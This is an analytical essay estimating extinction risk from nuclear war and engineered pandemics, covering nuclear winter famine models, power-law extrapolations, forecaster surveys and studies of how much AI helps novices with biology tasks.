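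The National Academies committee ran no models of its own and did not say which group was right. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that scientists at universities and civilian laboratories have tended to predict severe cooling, while those at weapons laboratories have tended to doubt it. He thinks the weapons laboratories have an institutional interest in the answer. Independent checks would therefore be useful, and a United Nations panel expects to publish its own study in 2027.

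Resolving the dispute over soot could change the expected death toll by billions, but it would change the chance of extinction much less. Even if the higher soot estimates are right, about a billion people survive in the famine model.

### Why there would probably be survivors

Some countries could still grow food. With 150 Tg of soot, Australia avoids the general starvation because its simulated wheat harvest falls only slightly or even grows. New Zealand also suffers less than most. The result for Australia depends heavily on one crop in one model, and both countries would probably receive large numbers of refugees. Still, smaller groups on islands and in remote parts of the southern hemisphere already fish, herd or farm for themselves, and a warring state would have little military reason to attack them.

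The famine model also leaves out many ways people could adapt. Farmers could plant crops that tolerate cold, build greenhouses or move to warmer land. People could eat seaweed, mushrooms or protein that bacteria make from methane. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* describes research on such foods by the organisation ALLFED, but calls for field trials in simulated nuclear winter conditions. These foods might save many people or come too late for most, but a few thousand survivors would need very little food.

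Famine also tends to stop before it kills everyone. If a country can feed a fifth of its people, the deaths of the rest do not by themselves reduce the food available to the survivors. Everyone would starve only if food production failed almost completely in every inhabited place for longer than any group's stores lasted. In the model, the cooling lasts for more than a decade but is worst in the first few years.

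The model also leaves out some harms. Farmers might lack fuel and fertiliser, and damage to the ozone layer would let in more ultraviolet light. These problems could kill a large share of the billion survivors, but it is hard to see how they would kill all of them.

### Could the survivors die out later?

Even if some people survived the second year, humanity could still die out later. The war might have destroyed the industries that make medicine, tools and fertiliser. Isolated groups could lose skills, fight each other or shrink until too few people were left to have children. A later epidemic or crop failure might then kill those who remained.

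In one calculation for the twenty-first century, which combines forecasts and personal guesses, the chance that a catastrophe leads to extinction depends heavily on how many people it kills. If it killed between 10% and 95% of humanity, the chance of extinction was 0.04% with the climate and infrastructure intact, and 2% with both badly damaged. If it killed more than 95%, those chances rose to 25% and 55%. Nuclear wars that killed more than 95% accounted for over half of the 0.3% total risk of extinction from nuclear war, even though wars that killed between 10% and 95% were 24 times as likely.

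The chances of 25% and 55% look too high. Five per cent of today's population is about 410 million people. For most of our species' history, there were far fewer people than that, and they lived without farms or industry. Some of them survived the last Ice Age. Societies also recovered from the Black Death. These comparisons have limits, because Ice Age people had survival skills that most people now lack, and the Black Death left fields and buildings standing. Even so, they suggest that humanity could lose modern industry, or most of its population, without going extinct.

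Extinction would also be less likely if more separate groups survived the war. Suppose there were 100 isolated groups, each with a 90% chance of dying out. If their fates were independent, the chance that all 100 died out would be about 1 in 38,000 (0.9^100). Adding a 1% chance of a common cause that killed every group would raise the total risk to just over 1%. The most obvious common causes after a nuclear war are cold and darkness, which would be worst in the first few years, when survivors would also have the most stored food and salvaged equipment.

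XPT superforecasters' medians implied a 1 in 54 chance that a nuclear catastrophe would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. The true chance is probably much lower, because many people survive in the famine model and many separate groups would then have to die out.

### Extrapolating from past wars

Another approach is to extend the statistical pattern of past wars. Many small wars and a few enormous ones can roughly fit a power law, in which the chance that a war kills at least *x* people falls as a power of *x*:

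**P(deaths ≥ *x*) = *C* × *x*^(−α)**

Here *C* is a constant, and a smaller exponent α means that very large wars are more common. Going from 100 million deaths to 8.2 billion multiplies *x* by 82, so it divides the probability by 82^α. With α = 0.5, about 11% of the wars that kill 100 million people would go on to kill 8.2 billion. The figure would be 1.2% with α = 1 and 0.13% with α = 1.5.

The 11% is the chance of 8.2 billion deaths or more. Practically all of it comes from impossible wars that kill more people than are alive, because the curve continues past the world's population, so it can't be read as a chance of extinction. With the same exponent, 7.8% of wars that kill at least 100 million people would kill at least 16.4 billion, twice the world's population.

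There are at least two ways to correct this. If every war beyond the limit counts as one that kills everybody, the answer remains 11%. Cutting the curve off at 8.2 billion deaths and rescaling the rest instead gives a chance of about 1 in 26 million that a war leaves 5,000 or fewer survivors. The two answers differ by a factor of almost three million, even though the exponent is the same.

We can't tell from past wars which correction is better, because even the Second World War killed fewer than 100 million people. The curve also leaves out harvests, remote islands and the reasons wars end. A war might stop spreading once governments and armies had collapsed, long before it killed everyone. But a new weapon could also make enormous wars more common than the historical pattern suggests.

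### How low can an estimate go?

In an online debate about Toby Ord's estimates, one researcher put the annual chance of extinction from nuclear war at 5.93 × 10^−12, or about 1 in 170 billion. The researcher read Ord as putting the annual chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 200,000, which is over 800,000 times higher. The researcher's own figure is low partly because it assumes only a one-in-a-million chance of extinction even if the world could not produce enough calories.

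The researcher also fitted a power law to war deaths between 1400 and 2000, measured as a share of world population. Using only the 33 deadliest years gave an estimated annual extinction risk below one in a billion. Including many milder years raised the estimate, because the curve is flatter across those years.

Critics replied that such a low estimate gives too little weight to the chance that the model is wrong. Suppose someone is 99% confident in the 1 in 170 billion estimate and 1% confident in another model that puts the risk at one in a million a year. The combined risk is then about 1 in 100 million a year (0.01 × 0.000001), roughly 1,700 times the original estimate. Almost all of that risk comes from the second model, so lowering the first model's estimate further would hardly change the total.

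The researcher answered that a model with alarming predictions may deserve very little weight if the history of war is evidence against it, just as a model in which a child might grow tall enough to reach the Sun deserves little. One critic agreed about height but said that several independent reasons support that conclusion, including the strength of bone, the supply of food and the length of a human life. The critic thought that fewer such reasons support the case against extinction by war, and added that a normal curve fitted to typical male heights would make a height of 2.42 metres seem practically impossible, yet people have grown that tall. The researcher replied that a curve fitted to the tallest people, like the one fitted to the deadliest years, would not have made such a height seem practically impossible.

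The critics have the better case against the 1 in 170 billion figure. Elsewhere in the debate, the researcher gave an annual risk of 5.53 × 10^−10, about 93 times as high, and estimates that differ this much don't justify such a precise figure. But doubt about a model doesn't set a minimum risk until someone chooses an alternative model and decides how much weight to give it. One of the critics admitted to having no model or bounds that seemed satisfactory.

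That critic could see a case for a starting estimate below one in a million a year, perhaps as low as one in a billion. Over 74 years, those rates amount to about 1 in 13,500 and 1 in 13.5 million. The higher probability is a tenth of the XPT superforecasters' median of 0.074% by 2100.

### What faster weapons research could change

These arguments mostly concern existing weapons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, which could produce far more destructive weapons.

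MacAskill and Moorhouse think a catastrophic nuclear winter is unlikely with today's arsenals, but much more likely if AI and robots expand industry so much that states can build arsenals many times larger. The total power of the world's explosives has grown rapidly before, rising ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s. However, the climate effects might not grow in proportion to the arsenals. Once the main cities had burned, additional warheads would have less fuel to ignite, and the National Academies note that the loss of sunlight may level off when smoke is already thick. Larger arsenals could still kill many more people directly and spread more fallout.

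Swarms of tiny drones would differ more from past wars. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that an armed drone the size of a large beetle would take up about 16 cubic centimetres. Ten billion of them, more than one for every person alive, would fill 160,000 cubic metres, less than the volume of a large aircraft hangar. They infer that someone might be able to build such a force quickly and in secret.

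The calculation shows only that the drones would fit in a hangar. To kill everyone, they would also need enough power to reach people on remote islands and a way to find people indoors or underground. Engineers have built agile flying robots the size of a bumblebee, but nobody has shown that billions of them could hunt down a population. If they could, they would remove one of the main reasons to expect survivors, which is how hard it is for an attacker to find and target everyone.

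MacAskill and Moorhouse also discuss atomically precise manufacturing, a proposed technology for building objects by guiding individual molecules into place. In principle, it could produce machines that copy themselves and have no natural enemies. Living cells show that some molecular machinery of this kind is possible, but a general-purpose version and its use as a weapon remain speculative.

The case that any of these weapons could cause extinction rests on argument, not on tests or data from past wars. Larger nuclear arsenals would need the fewest new inventions, but building them would still require extraordinary industrial growth, which is only a forecast. States at war would also have little reason to kill neutral populations on the other side of the world, let alone their own citizens. The new weapons would therefore add most to the risk of extinction if they could keep spreading or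 killing after their owners lost control of them, or if whoever controlled them wanted everyone dead.

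## How likely is a large epidemic caused by people, on purpose or by accident?

An engineered pathogen can threaten everyone only if somebody releases it, on purpose or by accident. Accidents and attacks need separate estimates because they have different causes. For example, better laboratory safety can prevent accidents but does little to stop a terrorist.

Most forecasts are about an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The XPT's threshold for a global catastrophe is about 8,000 times higher, so the chance of a large epidemic can be substantial even if the chance of extinction is very small.

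### Laboratory accidents

Pathogens have escaped from laboratories many times, but most escapes killed few people or none. In 1978, the year after the last natural case of smallpox, a woman died of the disease after catching it at a medical school in Birmingham, England, where researchers were studying the virus. In 1979, anthrax from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. In 2004, SARS escaped from a laboratory in Beijing, and health officials stopped the outbreak after nine infections and one death.

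A laboratory accident or a vaccine trial may have caused a far larger epidemic, the influenza that spread around the world in 1977 and killed about 700,000 people by a common estimate. The strain was almost identical to strains from about 1950, which suggests that someone had kept it frozen. Scientists still disagree about whether COVID-19 began with an accident.

The simplest way to estimate a rate is to count past epidemics in fractions, as the XPT's organisers did:

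**yearly rate = sum of the chances that each large epidemic was an escape ÷ number of years**

If the 1977 influenza had a 50% chance of being a laboratory escape and COVID-19 had a 30% chance, the expected number of escapes since 1945 would be 0.8, or about 1% a year over 81 years. If each had only a 10% chance, the rate would be about 0.25% a year. These percentages are invented to show how much the answer depends on two disputed events. The method also assumes that the number and safety of laboratories haven't changed since 1945, which is certainly false.

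Another way is to start from the laboratories themselves:

**yearly rate = laboratories × escapes per laboratory per year × chance that an escape becomes a large epidemic**

Suppose 100 laboratories work with pathogens that could cause a pandemic, each has an escape once in 500 years, and 5% of escapes become large epidemics. The chance of a large epidemic is then about 1% a year. If escapes were a tenth as common, it would be about 0.1%. Researchers have little data on the share of escapes that become large epidemics, because nearly all known escapes ended quickly. Ron Fouchier and Lynn Klotz used similar models of laboratory accidents and reached vastly different conclusions, as Luca Righetti of the research organisation GovAI notes in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*.

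### Deliberate attacks

States have built biological weapons far more often than they have used them. The United States ran a large programme until 1969. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them, then secretly expanded its own programme. Neither is known to have used them in a war. According to Williams, Japan's attack on China during the Second World War was the only case in the twentieth century in which a state killed at least 1,000 people with biological weapons.

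Many XPT forecasters thought this restraint would last because biological weapons have little strategic value. An army cannot aim an epidemic, which may infect its own soldiers and citizens. Such weapons are also difficult and expensive to develop, and there are few examples of them working well. States that want to kill large numbers of people already have bombs and missiles. But some forecasters thought that a country without nuclear weapons might want a pathogen as a deterrent, and that a group that wanted to kill everyone would not care that a pathogen cannot be aimed.

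Terrorists have tried to use biological weapons, with little success. By one count that Righetti cites, their biological attacks killed nine people between 1970 and 2019, five of them in the 2001 anthrax letter attacks in the United States. The FBI concluded that an anthrax researcher had sent those letters. Aum Shinrikyo failed several times to make biological weapons before it turned to nerve gas. A database of attacks and plots lists 48 attempts by individuals to obtain biological weapons, 10 of which succeeded, but obtaining a weapon is much easier than starting an epidemic, which no terrorist is known to have done.

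Lack of motive may be as great an obstacle to a deliberate epidemic as lack of skill. Al-Qaeda and ISIS had their scientists work on weapons that do not spread from person to person, perhaps because a contagious one could have killed their own supporters. But lone attackers have fewer allies to protect, and a few ideologies, including those of some doomsday cults, favour killing as many people as possible.

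The public record probably misses many attempts, since police do not have to report every plot they stop. It lists about eight American incidents this century involving the poison ricin. Some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend such an attack, over 30 times the recorded rate. But if a terrorist had killed 100,000 people with a pathogen, somebody would almost certainly have noticed the deaths, even if they mistook the cause.

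### What forecasters expected from AI

AI could make attacks more likely by giving more people the skills to carry them out. Researchers call this "uplift", meaning how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with other resources such as the internet.

The Forecasting Research Institute questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the 2025 study behind the 0.3% yearly estimate. The median expert raised that estimate to 1.5% on the assumption that AI would match the top virologists by early 2026, and superforecasters gave similar answers. Most participants did not expect a match until after 2030, so o3's result came much sooner than they expected. AI can probably also now perform strongly on long written questions about biological threats, a second capability that the study asked about.

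A later survey suggests that the experts' estimate did not rise to 1.5% after o3's result. Some months after that result, the Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists a similar question. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that their median was still 0.3%, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that caused a trillion dollars of damage. These were not the same 68 people who took the first survey, and some may not have known about o3. The first group may also have treated an early pass as a sign that AI would soon be much better at everything, and forecasters may have found a high test score less alarming once they had seen one.

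Experts in the earlier study also estimated the effect of safeguards. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, and at 0.4% if two sets of safeguards were also in place. That would remove about nine-tenths of the increase. One set would require AI companies to keep their most capable models private and make them harder to trick into answering dangerous questions. The other would require firms that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. These estimates are expert opinions about a hypothetical world, so they are better evidence that the safeguards are worth trying than that they would reduce the risk this much.

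### A laboratory trial with novices

A written test measures how well an AI system answers questions, but an attacker would also have to do the laboratory work. The non-profit Active Site tested whether AI helps with that work in a study of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and AI systems from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 only the internet. The AI systems ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

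From June to August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions, but nobody taught them the techniques. The three core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus of a kind not known to cause disease. Together, these tasks represented the main work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

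| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the one in growing cells came close. Participants with AI did reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps more often than those without it. Hong and colleagues estimated in an analysis added after the trial that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

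The AI systems gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA, and a novice was unlikely to spot these mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI system, probably because some laboratory skills are easier to copy from a video than to learn from text.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only 36% of the time. The result is stronger evidence against the very large effects people had expected. Active Site had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it.

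The result also applies only to a particular group using particular models for eight weeks. It doesn't show what trained biologists could do, or what novices could do with more time or better models. But Active Site supplied the equipment and materials and simplified some of the work, so a real attacker would face obstacles the participants didn't. Hong and colleagues caution against using the trial as an estimate of the worst case.

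Parry and colleagues had asked their 77 forecasters to predict the results, and the median predictions were that 27% would finish with AI and 12% without it. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 40% and 30%, while superforecasters predicted 16% and 8%. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters, who now knew the results, again estimated the risk of a large outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

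That change is modest and reasonable. An annual risk of 0.2% from 2027 to 2100 would give a total risk of about 14%, compared with 20% at 0.3%. The change in the median was also much smaller than the disagreement among forecasters. In the first survey, a quarter of them gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, a 200-fold difference.

The forecasters' median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% of participants finished with AI and 5% without it. But they predicted that only 7% would finish with AI in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

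The forecasts of 0.2% and 0.3% look rather low, given that they include accidents as well as attacks. At 0.3% a year, we would expect only about a quarter of an event since 1945. Anyone who thinks the 1977 influenza probably escaped from a laboratory would count more than half an event for that case alone, before adding COVID-19 or any risk of attack. Safer laboratories could justify a lower rate today, but the forecasters may also have given the disputed cases too little weight.

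### Turning test results into a yearly risk

Righetti has tried to work out how much a given level of uplift would add to the yearly risk. He considers only viruses engineered by lone attackers or very small groups, and counts epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people. States, larger groups and accidents are left for others to estimate. His model multiplies five factors:

**yearly risk = people × laboratory success × operational success × share who try each year × chance of an epidemic**

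Operational success covers everything an attacker must do outside the experiment, including avoiding the police. The second figure in a table cell applies if AI enables a further 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and can also help plan an attack.

| Factor | Biologists with PhDs | Science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
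| Could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would succeed outside the laboratory | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| **Yearly chance of a capable attack** | **0.60% → 1.21%** | **0.16% → 3.43%** | **0.05% → 1.04%** |

The last row multiplies the four above it. Adding the results across the groups gives a 0.81% yearly chance of a capable attack without the AI and 5.68% with it. Righetti thinks about 20% of such attacks would cause an epidemic, so the AI raises the yearly risk of an epidemic from 0.16% to 1.1%. His simulations, which allow for uncertainty in each factor, give 0.15% and 1.05%. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave lower median estimates of 0.1% without the AI and 0.6% with it. They had read a draft containing his estimates, which may have biased their answers towards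 his.

In this model, biologists with PhDs account for about three-quarters of the capable attacks without AI. AI shifts the likely attackers towards science graduates, who then account for 60% because there are so many of them. This shift makes the Active Site trial relevant. It found no sign of a ten-point increase among novices, although its tasks were easier than those in Righetti's scenario and its participants had less time.

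The least certain factor is the share of people who would try. Righetti starts from about two cases in 30 years in which someone with a science degree might have pursued an epidemic weapon if one had been within reach, and compares them with events such as assassination attempts on American presidents. He also assumes AI would double the share of people who try, both among science graduates and among others, because an attack would look more likely to succeed. Without that assumption, the risk in the table would rise to 0.7% instead of 1.1%, so almost half of the increase depends on a guess.

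His ranges are correspondingly wide, from 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI and from 0.15% to 12.75% with it. Righetti was an author of both the 2025 forecast and the Active Site trial, so the main sources are less independent than they look. His model is most useful for showing which facts would change the answer.

### Newer models and trained users

AI developers became more worried about biological risks during 2025. In April, OpenAI said its models were close to being able to substantially increase the risk of bioterrorism, according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*. In May, Anthropic reported that people using Claude Opus 4 performed 2.53 times as well on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons, and introduced stricter safeguards.

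Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's capabilities and risks, reports a study of people with more training, 33 biologists with PhDs. Those who used the model to plan for a catastrophic biological scenario scored 0.64 out of 1, against 0.37 for those with only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully workable. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the study involved no laboratory work, but it suggests that experts get some help from the model too.

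The OpenAI results were more mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex answered 43.8% of the questions correctly on a test about fixing laboratory procedures, compared with 54% for human experts. OpenAI's o3 had matched the virologists on a different test.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices using language models were about four times as accurate on written biology questions as novices without them. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. But the models scored higher on their own than novices did using them, which suggests the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give. Easier interfaces might therefore help novices more, even if the models got no better at biology.

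Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* suggests that the danger depends on whom AI helps most, and Righetti's figures show why. If AI enabled every biologist in his table to make the virus, the yearly risk of an epidemic caused by them would rise from 0.12% to 0.6%. It could rise further only if more of them tried or more of their attacks succeeded. If AI did the same for every science graduate, the yearly risk from that group would reach about 3%, even if they were no more willing to attack than they are now.

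Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, or of trained biologists using any model. Until someone does, the forecasters' 0.2% is a reasonable starting point for the risk with mid-2025 models, though the disputed escapes are a reason to raise it. The risk with current models is probably higher still, because they have more knowledge and the trial gives no reason to think that this will never help in a laboratory.

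### How deadly would the epidemic be?

As far as anyone knows, nobody has ever deliberately started an epidemic on this scale, so Righetti bases his death tolls on natural epidemics. His central estimate is 2.5 million deaths, or about one person in 3,300, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. An epidemic would have to be about 330 times as deadly as his central estimate to reach the XPT's threshold for a global catastrophe.

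Williams reports that XPT forecasters most often put the historical rate of epidemics that killed more than 1% of humanity within five years at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, though most thought medicine and public health had since reduced the risk. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study thought epidemics caused by people were far less likely to kill more than 100 million than the record of natural epidemics would suggest. Righetti thinks this may be because a virus that could kill that many is much harder to make deliberately.

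AI could weaken that obstacle by helping people discover new viruses. In Righetti's scenario where this happens, the yearly risk from lone attackers rises to 1.3% and the central estimate of deaths rises to 10 million, or about one in 800 people worldwide.

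## Could an engineered pathogen kill everyone?

The number of people who survive a disease depends on how many catch it and how many of those die:

**survivors = population × (1 − share infected × share of the infected who die)**

If a pathogen infected all 8.2 billion people and killed 99.99% of them, about 820,000 would survive, which is 164 times the XPT's extinction threshold of 5,000. If 1% of people avoided infection, about 83 million would survive, including the 82 million who were never infected.

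| Survivors | 50% of infected die | 99% die | 99.99% die | All die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% infected | 4.3 billion | 488 million | 411 million | 410 million |
| 99% infected | 4.1 billion | 163 million | 83 million | 82 million |
| 100% infected | 4.1 billion | 82 million | 820,000 | 0 |

Infecting everyone is probably harder than killing everyone infected, although the two shares matter equally in the formula. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, point out that rabies kills almost everyone who goes untreated, whereas even a disease as common as chickenpox has been found in only a little over 95% of some populations. A disease that infected 95% of people worldwide would leave about 410 million alive even if it killed everyone it infected. If a disease is very deadly, the chance of extinction therefore depends mainly on whether it reaches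 isolated people.

The formula leaves out deaths from the breakdown of society. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a "wildfire" scenario in which a pandemic disrupts food, water, power and policing. The disruption could kill many city dwellers who never caught the disease, but people who farm or fish for themselves would be less affected. They also wouldn't face the darkness and failed harvests of a nuclear winter.

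### Why extinction would be hard

People change their behaviour when a disease frightens them. Restrictions in Wuhan and the surrounding province may have reduced COVID-19 cases 67-fold by the end of February 2020, according to research that the philosopher David Thorstad cites. A deadlier disease would probably frighten people more. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who co-wrote the 2017 paper and went on to run the biosecurity programme at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, said in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that COVID-19 might have been easier to contain if it had been much more lethal, as SARS was.

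A pathogen would also have to kill the few people who may be genetically resistant to it. Evolution often selects against the deadliest strains, because a host who dies quickly has less time to infect others.

The worst epidemics in history all left survivors. The Black Death killed over a quarter of Europeans, and by one estimate, diseases that colonists brought to the Americas killed about 90% of the indigenous population. Among the peoples Millett and Snyder-Beattie list, the Western Abenaki of north-eastern America lost the largest share, 98%. They had no immunity and faced several new diseases at once. If only 2% of today's world population survived, that would still be 164 million people.

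ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that disease contributed to 3.7% of the known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. Most of the documented cases involve amphibians. The only confirmed mammal is a rat from Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean, which had no distant population to carry on the species. Humans live on every inhabited continent and thousands of islands, and can identify what is killing them.

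### What deliberate design could change

Most of this evidence concerns natural diseases. Natural selection favours pathogens that spread, whether or not they kill, so it doesn't tend to produce one that kills everybody. Someone designing a pathogen could aim to do so. Millett and Snyder-Beattie say that no known disease combines the worst levels of contagiousness, lethality and resistance to treatment, but that each is found in some disease, and that biotechnology might allow people to combine them.

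That is a reason for concern, though it doesn't show that such a combination is possible. Some of the trade-offs may come from how bodies and pathogens work, in which case a designer would face them too. A pathogen would also keep evolving after its release, and would probably become less deadly.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the best historical test, but it is hard to interpret. Thorstad quotes an expert who concluded that the programme never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of even one battle. However, an army needs a weapon it can control, which is a different requirement from global spread, and the programme relied on 1980s biology.

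An attacker might release several pathogens. Suppose two pathogens would each infect 99% of humanity on their own. If escaping one did not affect a person's chance of escaping the other, only 0.01% of humanity, or 820,000 people, would escape both. But if the people who escaped the first lived on islands that had closed their harbours, the same precaution would protect them from the second.

### Mirror life

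Some proposed organisms, such as mirror bacteria, might not need human hosts. Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins, and mirror bacteria would use the opposite forms. Nobody has yet made a working mirror bacterium, according to the 2026 review *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria*.

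In December 2024, a group of scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* puts their number at 38. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several had hoped to create such organisms but changed their minds after studying the danger. Immune systems recognise molecules largely by their shape, so those of humans and many animals and plants might fail to respond to mirror bacteria. The natural predators of bacteria might also be unable to digest them.

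If the warning is right, mirror bacteria could persist in soil and wildlife and remain a danger after the first outbreak among people ended. Birds or insects might still carry them to an island that turned away ships. The survivor formula would then estimate survivors only at one point in time, because people who escaped infection at first could catch the disease later.

Even so, extinction might take a long time. Suppose infection killed 5% of the survivors each year and births exceeded other deaths by 2% of the population. A population of 82 million would shrink by about 3% a year and take roughly 320 years to fall below 5,000. People would have that long to find a treatment or a safer way to live, if they could still do science. With a higher death rate, they would have much less time.

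The biology is very uncertain. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Snyder-Beattie put the chance that a release would be catastrophic at more than 10% but not more than 80%. He expects mirror bacteria to have trouble finding nutrients and to adapt slowly, so they might exist almost everywhere in tiny amounts without taking over whole ecosystems. *Moderately skeptical of risks of mirror biology* points out that the warning does not extend to mirror viruses, which would probably be unable to use our cells to reproduce. *Microbial Primer*, a 2026 introduction to the subject, lists many unknowns but describes the danger as serious enough to avoid direct experiments. Researchers can learn something from safer work, such as studying natural immune responses to mirror molecules.

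Mirror life does not yet exist. The scientists behind the 2024 warning thought it was at least a decade away, and Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, gives a range of 10 to 30 years. Snyder-Beattie once put the chance that mirror life would cause human extinction at 1% to 2%. He thinks scientists' growing agreement not to make it has reduced the risk by a factor of two to four, perhaps to 0.25%, though his figures also allow a risk as high as 1%. His percentages are a personal judgement.

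### Three models of the risk

Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the risk from biological weapons and dangerous research in three ways.

| Model | Main evidence | Risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Opinions at a 2008 conference | 0.05% to 2% |
| Dangerous research | Estimated rates of laboratory accidents | 0.00016% to 0.008% |
| Power law | Past terrorist attacks and wars | 0.005% to 0.014% |

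The highest figure is 12,500 times the lowest. The survey's only estimate for an engineered pandemic is the median answer of 2%, since the low end of its range is the median for a natural pandemic. The survey was informal, and its respondents had chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophes. Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe the answers as probably very subjective and unreliable.

The research model starts from a report for the US government, which put the yearly chance that an American laboratory accident would cause a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied the result by four to include other countries, which gave a yearly chance of 0.016% to 0.8%. They assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would cause an existential catastrophe, a term that also covers a permanent collapse of civilisation that some people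 survive.

They call their figure of 1 in 10,000 for the chance that a pandemic leads to extinction "somewhat arbitrary", and there is almost no evidence on which to base it. The result depends heavily on this figure. If they had chosen 1 in 100, the top of the range would have been 0.8% per century, not far below the survey's 2%.

The power-law model extrapolates from the death tolls of past attacks. With an exponent of 0.5, the chance that an attack kills more than five billion people is (5 billion)^(−0.5), or about 1 in 71,000. If there is one attack a year and a tenth of attacks on that scale lead to extinction, the yearly risk of extinction is 0.00014%. A similar calculation for wars uses an exponent of 0.41 and assumes that a new war starts every two years and that biological weapons cause a tenth of the most extreme death tolls. It gives a yearly risk of 0.00005%.

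If the exponent for terrorism were 0.6 instead of 0.5, the estimate would be about a ninth as high. Like the curve for war deaths, this one also implies impossible death tolls. With an exponent of 0.5, 78% of the attacks that kill more than five billion people would kill more people than are now alive. The data may also mix deaths with injuries. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite Aum Shinrikyo as an example of an attack with over 1,000 casualties, but its attacks injured thousands and killed 22 people by Ord's count.

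They consider the two lower models conservative because neither allows for technology that would make advanced weapons much easier to build. That is a fair point about the chance of an attack, but none of the three models includes evidence about who would escape infection, which is the main reason to expect survivors.

### Are the high estimates exaggerated?

Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, argues that Ord did not justify his 1 in 30 estimate for engineered pandemics. He says Ord lists laboratory escapes, recounts the history of weapons programmes and cites Aum Shinrikyo, but never shows how any of these could lead to an existential catastrophe. The roughly thousand-page US government report on dangerous research does not mention existential risk, and the largest death toll it modelled was 80 million.

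Thorstad also objects to the idea that cheaper biotechnology will give extremists the means to kill everyone. Ord asks what will happen when more people can create a pandemic, and Thorstad replies that a question is not an argument. He cites specialists who expect terrorists to use imperfect pathogens and crude methods, and he says most experts are deeply sceptical of estimates like Ord's. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's lower models give risks far below Ord's, but Thorstad thinks even those lack credible support.

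Thorstad wrote that nobody would expect 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 to produce even one existential catastrophe. A reader defending Ord's figure answered that the right comparison is with 10,000 different pandemics, some of which might kill over half or even 90% of those infected. The same reader argued that biology may be far more dangerous in 2085 than in 2023, and that nobody can have direct evidence of that yet. Another reader replied that vaccines and protective equipment will improve too, so the overall effect is unclear, and that Ord's figure still seemed too high.

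Critics have also challenged the claim about expert opinion, which relies on a few groups. Some of the experts may have meant only that a catastrophe is very unlikely soon, which would still allow for a larger risk later in the century.

Thorstad is right that Ord's evidence does not lead to 1 in 30. We can check that figure against the forecasts of large human-caused epidemics. The estimate of 0.2% a year implies about a 14% chance of such an epidemic by 2100, while Ord's figure implies about a 2.5% chance of existential catastrophe over the same period. For both to be right, about 18% of the futures with such an epidemic would have to include an existential catastrophe. If the yearly risk rose to 1.5%, the chance of an epidemic would be 67%, and nearly 4% of those futures would still have to include a catastrophe. Even that seems high for diseases that spread from person to person, given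 how many people would probably escape infection.

But a weak argument for a high estimate doesn't show that the risk is tiny. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that he puts the chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival at 1% to 3%, far above the estimates from the two lower models in his 2017 paper. Organisms that persist without human hosts could reasonably justify part of that gap. For ordinary contagious diseases, the lower models seem closer to the truth, though their exact numbers mean little.

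### Helping some people survive

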